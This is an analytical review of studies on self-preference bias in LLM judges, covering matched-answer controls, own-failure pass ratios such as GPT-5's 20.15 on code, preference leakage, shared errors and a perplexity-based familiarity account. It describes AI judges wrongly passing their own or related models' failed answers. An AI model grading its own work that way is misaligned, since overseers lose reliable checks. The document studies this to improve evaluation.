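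Suppose that a judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. It votes for itself in 90% of those 60 and in 50% of the other 40. Then

bias = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14

The judge gives itself 74 votes, 54 earned and 20 unearned, which is 14 more than it deserves.

By this formula, a judge can also have a large bias without favouring anyone. If it always picks at random, earned and unearned self-preference are both 0.5, and the bias is 0.5 minus the accuracy. A weak model whose answers are better 10% of the time would then seem to overrate itself by 40 points, and a strong model whose answers are better 90% of the time would seem to underrate itself by the same amount.

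This probably explains most of the 41.7 points that *Beyond the Surface* found for Qwen2.5-0.5B. When Roytburg and colleagues examined the same pairing, the model gave its own worse answers 49.8% of the vote, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

Random voting also complicates two other findings in *Beyond the Surface*. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, Llama's bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The paper takes these results as evidence that style and training data contribute to self-preference. But both changes may also have brought the competing answers closer in quality. That would move a weak model's accuracy towards 50% and shrink its measured bias, even if its votes were random.

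### The matched-answer control

Since only the unearned votes can inflate a judge's opinion of itself, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on those. Their question is whether the judge would have voted for the same kind of bad answer from somebody else. The test works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's, according to the answer key or the neutral judges.
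2. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and average the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that is also worse than the opponent's.
4. Measure the probability that the judge votes for this substitute. If several models can supply one, average the results.
5. Subtract the probability for the substitute from the probability for the judge's own answer.

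The question and the opponent's answer stay the same, so a judge that is simply bad at this question should be about as bad with the substitute. Anything left after the subtraction is specific to the judge's own answer.

In the worked example, the judge gave its own worse answers a probability of 0.50. If it gives the substitutes 0.45, the excess is 0.05. It would then have cast 18 of its 20 unearned votes for the substitutes as well, so only 2 can be attributed to favouritism. The researchers average the excess over all the questions and test whether it is reliably above zero with a paired t-test.

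### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, which together covered 37,448 pairs of answers, 16 models and 9 datasets. One experiment was by Chen and colleagues, and another came from *Beyond the Surface*. A third came from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which used news summaries and was the first to link self-preference to self-recognition. The fourth used reading-comprehension questions.

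On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, though about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Negative results offset positive ones in this average, so it does not mean that every judge has a small bias.

The results for Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, show how the control changes the picture.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the control, in points |
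|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The larger models voted for their own worse answers less often, as *Beyond the Surface* would predict. But the part of those votes specific to their own answers grew, and it made up about half of them for the 32B model. Small models' mistakes mostly have nothing to do with authorship, and as large models make fewer of these mistakes, a real preference for their own answers becomes visible.

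Removing judging error can therefore reverse the ranking of judges. On the coding tasks, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest unearned self-preference of the eleven judges, at 50.1%, but no excess. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest, at 25.8%, but the largest excess, at 10.3 points. A developer who chose a judge by the raw figures would reject Qwen2.5-3B, which is merely unreliable, and might pick Qwen2.5-72B, which favours itself most.

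In maths, the excess was reliably above zero for only two of the eleven judges, Qwen2.5-32B (12.4 points) and Qwen2.5-72B (20.0 points). The 72B figure comes from just 20 questions, because the model got so few wrong. That model's raw rate was 54%, below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities over the two orders, while Chen and colleagues counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a full vote for the winner.

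The excess was largest on MMLU, at 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Seven of the eleven judges had a significant excess on MMLU, which is surprising for a multiple-choice test with clear right answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have led these models to favour certain ways of arguing, which they also use in their own answers. The excess was smaller but significant for all three judges tested on translation (3 to 8 points) and on truthfulness (9 to 12 points).

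On the news summaries, the excess was negative, between −18 and −23 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on two sets of articles. Both judges were more likely to vote for a worse summary when another model had written it than when they had written it themselves. The apparent favouritism therefore disappears on the task where researchers first linked it to self-recognition.

This result is weaker evidence that these judges dislike their own writing, because the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B). A substitute may have been better than GPT-4's summary, even though both were worse than the opponent's. GPT-4 would then have had a good reason to give the substitute more votes.

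### The limits of matching answers by outcome

The same weakness affects the whole method, because two answers count as a match if both lose to the same opponent, even if one loses narrowly and the other badly. For maths, code and multiple-choice questions, "wrong" at least means the same thing for both answers. For summaries and open-ended requests, other models decide which answer is worse, and the three neutral judges agreed only moderately (between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

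Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the substitutes came from models about as capable as the judge. They compared each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes, and the two were closely correlated. This supports the averaged results, but doesn't guarantee that the two answers to any single question were equally bad. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference, so a preference for related models doesn't seem to be masking self-preference in these results.

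The control can also fail on multiple-choice questions when the judge and the substitute give different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is C, the judge answered B and the substitute chose D. The judge may vote for its own answer more often because it still concludes that B is right, and it would do the same for anyone who chose B. The control would count this as an excess even though authorship played no part.

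To deal with this, the researchers repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. In a second check, they used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The table gives the excess, averaged across maths, coding and MMLU, for the three judges whose excess stayed positive under every method.

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
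|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

Agreement with the same wrong answer may explain some of the excess for Qwen2.5-72B, but not for the other two judges, which gave more votes to their own version of a wrong answer than to another model's version. The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of substitutes, and for four of the other eight judges, even its direction changed between methods. The evidence for a preference beyond judging error is therefore fairly good for a few large models and poor for the rest.

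Roytburg and colleagues also measured the entropy of each vote, which is highest when the judge is split evenly between the two answers and zero when it is certain. On questions the judge had got wrong, entropy was similar whether the judge was assessing its own answer or a substitute (the correlation was 0.85). They take this as a sign that general uncertainty drives the votes, rather than favouritism. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge leans towards, so the vote differences are much better evidence. For example, a judge that gives its own answer 55% and a substitute 45% is equally uncertain both times but still favours itself by 10 points.

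Even a reliable excess preference for the judge's own answer does not establish the cause, because that answer differs from the substitute in wording as well as authorship. The judge could be recognising its own answer, favouring familiar text, or both.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen and colleagues reported that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before judging. The rate was lowest for versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to produce long chains of reasoning. This would be a convenient remedy, since it needs only a change of prompt or model.

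But reasoning could lower the rate just by making the judge better at the task, as it did when GPT-4 graded other models' maths answers. To test whether it also reduces favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues asked five ordinary models to reason step by step and applied the matched-answer control again. The table gives the excess in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Maths | MMLU | Coding |
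|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, the excess fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five in coding. In maths, it doubled for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from slightly negative to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Reasoning often reduces the excess, but developers can't rely on it to do so. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more questions. In maths, Qwen2.5-14B had 28 wrong answers in the test without reasoning and 122 in the test with it.

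On MMLU, the raw and corrected figures moved in opposite directions for some judges. With reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 68% of the time instead of 65%, but its corrected excess fell by more than half. It accepted wrong answers in general more often, while showing less preference for its own over others'.

*Beyond the Surface* also found no clear advantage for models trained specifically for reasoning. It compared three models built on the same 32B version of Qwen2.5. The ordinary assistant overrated itself by 2.6 points, one reasoning model by 4.8 and the other by 0.6. The paper did not use matched answers, so these differences may include judging error.

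### Newer judges and equal-quality answers

The judges in these experiments date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, including several from 2025, and matched answers by quality instead of by failure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests a score from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

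Yang and colleagues then counted how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation. They subtracted a baseline, how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. The baseline is needed because some judges change their verdict so often when the order changes that they rarely choose any answer twice.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little preference either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, choosing its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. So many strong preferences for other models' answers would be hard to explain if self-preference were a general property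 of language models.

Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general style preferences, although they say it does. The baseline counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the one to be chosen. A preference for long answers raises the count for the longer answer and lowers it for the shorter one, so it cancels out of the baseline. If the judge also writes long answers, that preference still adds to its measured self-preference. LongCat's result could therefore reflect a preference for a style it happens to use, and Claude's could reflect a preference for a style it doesn't use. The matched-answer control doesn't fully remove style preferences either, since a substitute may be written in a style the judge favours less.

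One way to close that gap is to test models on a task where they make selections instead of writing text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that blind self-preference disappeared. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the paper found that a small effect remained in the opposite direction.

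The task also matters. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges were too lenient towards their own answers even on rubrics that a program can check.

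## Self-preference on checkable tasks and preference for related models

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears when every requirement has a definite answer, as it should if it were only a matter of taste. They used twelve models from five families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Every model answered the same requests and judged all twelve models' answers, one requirement at a time.

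Two of the three sets of requests come with programs that check the answers. IFEval, the instruction-following test with the no-commas rule, has 541 requests. The researchers also used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests that a correct solution must pass. The judge had to say whether the code passed each test. The third set, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of which call for judgement, such as whether the tone is suitable.

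### Passing one's own failures

To separate self-preference from general leniency, Pombal and colleagues look only at requirements that an answer fails, and compare two rates:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

The denominator is the judge's average rate across all models outside its family. Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 requirements and it wrongly passes 15 of them, or 30%. It also passes 20% of one unrelated model's failures and 10% of another's, which average 15%. The ratio is 30/15, or 2. A ratio of 1 means that the judge passes its own failures at the same rate as it passes those of unrelated models on average.

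The table gives the results for nine of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
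| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve ratios were reliably above 1, so definite criteria don't prevent self-preference. On IFEval, the ratios ran from 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.47 for GPT-5, and only two were reliably above 1. GPT-5's ratio is based on only 32 failures, of which it passed seven. Some judges passed almost every failed answer, so their ratios could not be much above 1. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models', so its ratio was 1.03 and could not have exceeded 1.04.

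### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5's ratio is so large mainly because it almost never passes other models' failures. It wrongly passed 252 of 17,722 failures by unrelated models, compared with 128 of its own 337. Llama 4 Maverick passed twice as large a share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.34 because it passed other models' failures nearly as often. The difference between the two rates shows the size of the effect better. It is 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Maverick and 17 for GPT-oss-120B. GPT-5 still comes first, but by much less.

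GPT-5 could still reach 97% accuracy because its own code rarely failed. The code passed 94% of the tests, and the 128 wrong passes would raise that figure by at most 2.3 points.

Models that program well also make subtler mistakes. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in solutions that the twelve judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Pombal and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios among solutions of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude's.

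Other judges missed many of GPT-5's failures too. When five models from different families voted, the majority passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least part of its high ratio must come from bugs that are hard for any judge to see. Length may add to the difficulty, since the ratio across all the judges was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own solutions and 5.3 for the longest quarter.

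GPT-5 may also have misread some problems in the same way when writing and when judging. The matched-answer control would test for this by using a substitute that makes the same mistake, but the study did not include it. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 should not check its own code, but weaker evidence that it favours that code because of who wrote it.

### Medical answers and judging formats

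No program can check verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as correct. By this standard, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and Gemma 3 4B had one of 1.16, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.71) judged their own answers more strictly than others'. The vote can hide bias because five of the judges contributed to it. When the researchers removed the OpenAI model's vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

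To see how this affects published scores, they measured how far each judge's score for each model differed from the majority's score, then subtracted that judge's average difference. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, while Gemma 3 12B took 2.1 points off its own score. Four of the models scored between 57 and 61, so a bonus of four or five points could easily change their order.

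Self-preference accounts for only part of the 10.9 points. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so its answers may have qualities that raise its ratings from many judges but not from the majority vote.

Self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although these estimates are imprecise. It was also slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, where a lenient judge must overlook the fault.

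The judging format matters more. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one or checked it against a rubric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when another model's answer is beside it. A slight preference may also be enough to decide a direct comparison, whereas to favour its own answer under a rubric, a judge has to mark a failed requirement as satisfied.

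Judging answers on several criteria separately can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The judges' self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

More reasoning did not reduce measured self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.98 at the default setting to about 1.6, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. A judge that catches more of every model's failures, including its own, can still end up with a higher ratio, so this rise doesn't show that reasoning made Claude more biased.

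### Are more capable judges fairer?

In the equal-quality comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was close to neutral, but the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answers 23 points more often than the baseline.

The researchers also tested how well each model could judge, using 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the model with the strongest self-preference, also picked the better answer most often, 87% of the time.

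Yang and colleagues call the six capable, self-favouring models "Machiavellian", but nothing in the data shows that the models act strategically. The capability test also seems to have underrated some models. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5-Air picked the better answer only 51% to 55% of the time, close to chance. Models this strong can normally tell a good answer from a bad one, so the single-letter answer format probably lowered their scores.

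The claim that capable models are no fairer therefore holds for the thirteen good judges, but greater capability does not always make bias worse. The matched-answer results for Qwen2.5, where the excess grew with model size, cover only one model family.

Contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, Anthropic tested whether Claude models gave transcripts higher scores when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, clearly did. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. But the test measures the effect of naming the author, so a model that showed little bias could still favour its own style when the author isn't named.

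### Preference for related models

Self-preference often extends to related models. Pombal and colleagues calculated a family ratio by replacing the judge's own failures in the numerator of the formula with those of related models. On LiveCodeBench, this ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.6 to 1.7 for the two Claude models, but 0.94 for Gemma 3 12B. On HealthBench, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B favoured related models, while the Llama and Claude models were stricter with them.

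GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of the failing code written by GPT-5, a related model, and 20% of its own. A preference for its own work can't explain that difference, but subtler bugs in GPT-5's code could. Related models may also share weaknesses, so they tend to miss each other's bugs.

Preference for related models does not appear in every coding test. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, working as coding agents, did not rate code from their own companies more favourably.

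A study of image captioning provides more detailed evidence. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models each caption 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. The researchers rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, to make harsh and generous judges comparable, and then did the same for the scores each writer received. A final score of 1 means that a judge rated a writer one standard deviation above the twelve judges' average for that writer.

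All twelve models rated their own captions above that average, both with and without the reference captions. When the judges had references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible score with twelve judges is about 3.3. But the scores measure only how unusual a judge's opinion is, so a very small difference in points can produce a score of 3 if the other eleven judges nearly agree.

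Four of the models use a version of Qwen as their language component. They tended to favour one another, with nine of their twelve ratings of each other above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in the LLaVA line, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One of these reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and its component for connecting images to language, and the other builds on data from the first.

These preferences fit the shared-training explanation, but Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies. One may have been trained on the other's output, or both on similar data. The researchers could not check, because commercial developers keep their training data secret.

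Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that related models can inherit a bias. Both Gemma models and both Qwen 3 models in their test favoured their own answers, while all three Kimi models and the two larger Llama models favoured other models' answers. The three DeepSeek models were not all biased in the same direction. But the study did not separate self-preference from family preference, so it cannot show how much of each judge's bias also benefits related models.

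### Training a model on the judge's answers

A controlled test of shared training requires building related models. *Preference Leakage* used three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits picked up from other models. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

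The leakage score compares the win rates that two teachers give the same student. Suppose that GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above that. The score is the mean of the two teachers' excesses, each calculated for the teacher's own student.

The score was 23.6% for Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training answers.

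| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same developer and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second row has two figures because the researchers ran that test with repeated requests and with new ones. Its high scores show that a preference can pass through an intermediate model. Scores rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. When the researchers showed the students a few of the teacher's answers as examples instead of training them on those answers, the score was −2.7%.

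The fall in the last two rows probably exaggerates how quickly the preference fades, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker judges than the models they replaced. A judge that votes at random gives every student a 50% win rate, so its leakage score is zero whatever its relationship to them.

The effect also depended on which teachers the researchers paired. Scores were between 16% and 28% whenever Gemini was one of the two, but only −0.1% and 1.7% when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3. This suggests that judges do not always favour their own students. GPT-4o and Llama may reward similar answers, although they come from different companies.

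Style accounts for much of the preference. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. The judges could not identify their own students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time. The answers therefore contained clear traces of the teacher, which affected the judges' choices even though the judges could not identify the source.

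### When models make the same mistakes

Shared training can also affect verdicts through shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. In its basic form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

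Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, they are 14 points above chance out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity of 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

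Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for the strongest judges.

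The paper calls this "affinity bias", after human recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is judging error, since a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other companies. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore give less protection as models improve.

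### Panels of judges

Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce bias. If the members' biases differ, a vote should cancel many of them. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues' panel of models from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the panel did not reliably reduce the ratio for any member.

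A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges make. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that all twelve models had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail". The five judges tended to pass the same bad answers. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 0 is chance.

The paper concludes that a panel's success depends most on the accuracy of its members and less on the variety of model families. Its regression doesn't support this, because the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's own ratio. That average was higher in panels with more accurate members, which is expected because GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge and the one with the highest ratio.

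The image-captioning study had more success with a panel of five models, weighted to match human ratings. The panel favoured captions by its members and by the other models far less than individual models favoured their own. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one set of human ratings and slightly less on another. Koyama and colleagues note that running several models for each judgement is expensive.

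### Does the preference reach all AI systems?

Shared training helps to predict which AI systems' answers these judges preferred. A bias towards AI systems in general would not explain why they preferred some of those systems to others. But the competing answers all came from AI systems, so the judges could also have a weaker bias towards AI in general.

The fading alone does not rule out group identification either, since people often favour close relatives over distant ones and still side with both against outsiders. The failed identification test in *Preference Leakage* is a better objection, because a judge that can't identify its students' answers is unlikely to be favouring them as members of its group.

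Shared training could also lead models to prefer AI text to human text without any group loyalty. Most models are probably related to some degree, so even two from different companies may write more like each other than like most people. A judge would then favour closely related models most, other AI systems less and human writers least. The product, paper and film tests only partly fit this pattern, because Żatuchin found little or no extra preference in them for a judge's own text.

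If strong models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, judges may become lenient towards capable models from every developer, which could look like solidarity among AI systems. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing judges human and AI answers that contain the same mistake and saying who wrote each one. A judge that is lenient because it shares the mistake should accept both equally often, while a judge that favours AI should accept the AI's answer more often.

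## Familiarity as an explanation: preference for predictable text

If a judge favours text it finds predictable, it will tend to prefer its own answers, those of related models and AI-written text in general, even when it has no information about who wrote them.

### How predictability could produce both biases

Training adjusts a language model to give the text in its training data a higher probability. Further training on example conversations does the same for the style of a helpful assistant. The model uses these same probabilities to write, so its own text is predictable to it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perplexity Trap* that AI text is even more predictable because models tend to lose rare kinds of text during training and common methods of choosing words discard unlikely ones.

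Text written by one model is often predictable to another too. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the perplexity of human-written passages and of versions rewritten by Meta's Llama 2. The rewritten versions had lower perplexity for Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company, in all 12 text collections.

A simple rule shows how this could lead to both biases. Suppose a judge compares texts A and B as follows:

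preference for A = quality of A − quality of B + k × (log perplexity of B − log perplexity of A)

The judge scores text on quality alone if k is zero and adds a bonus for predictability if k is positive. Suppose the judge's perplexity is 5 on its own text, 6 on another model's and 12 on a person's, and all three texts are equally good. The judge favours its own text over the other model's by k × log(6/5), or 0.18k, and the other model's text over the person's by k × log(12/6), or 0.69k. With these invented numbers, the judge has a weak self-preference and a much stronger preference for AI text. Żatuchin found a similar pattern in the product, paper and film tests.

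A preference for predictable text doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a judge with this preference would also choose a person's clichéd text over an AI's unusual text.

It is less clear why k should be positive. A model computes word probabilities as it reads, so it has information about how predictable the text is, but judging prompts don't include predictability as a criterion. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may be about subjects that were rare in the judge's training data and that it doesn't fully understand.

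### Comparing judges with people at equal perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues proposed the familiarity explanation after measuring self-preference in eight judges, most of them from 2023. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

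bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference gives a bias of 0.52, the largest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open models, also had a clear bias, while three of the judges slightly underrated their own answers.

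GPT-4's figure may be too high. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. Individual votes are noisy, so some of the 278 votes against GPT-4 probably went to answers that most people would have thought worse, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree with those votes.

To look for the cause, the researchers calculated the perplexity of both answers for the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Suppose the first answer is much more predictable, and people choose it 60% of the time while the judge chooses it 75% of the time. People's preference may reflect quality, since clear writing is often predictable, so only the judge's extra 15 percentage points would count as a possible effect of familiarity.

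This analysis covers six judges, because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities it needs. Four of them (both Vicuna models, Koala and oasst-pythia-12b) responded to predictability more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four favoured the more predictable answer about equally often whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series also favoured predictable text more than people did. The collection contained none of their own answers, so self-recognition cannot explain the preference. This is the study's best evidence that a judge can favour predictable text by other authors.

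The evidence that familiarity explains self-preference is weaker because the analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. One of GPT-4's verdicts suggests a different cause. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the policies it learned in training, such as stating its limits. That preference would be about content and could exist even if both answers were equally predictable.

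Oasst-pythia-12b's ratings are also hard to explain by familiarity alone. Its own answers were more predictable to it than others' answers were, and it favoured predictable answers more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own. Something else about its answers must have lowered its ratings of them.

### Self-preference among equally predictable answers

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own answers and other models' answers alike when they were equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with the nine open-weight judges in their study. For each judge, they sorted the answers of all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity. Within each group, they recalculated how often judges wrongly passed their own failed answers compared with those of unrelated models.

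In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on the programming problems (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on the medical conversations (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on the instruction-following test (0.89 to 1.03). The other quarters are uninformative because very few of a judge's own answers fell into them. On the programming problems, for example, the ratio in the third quarter was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

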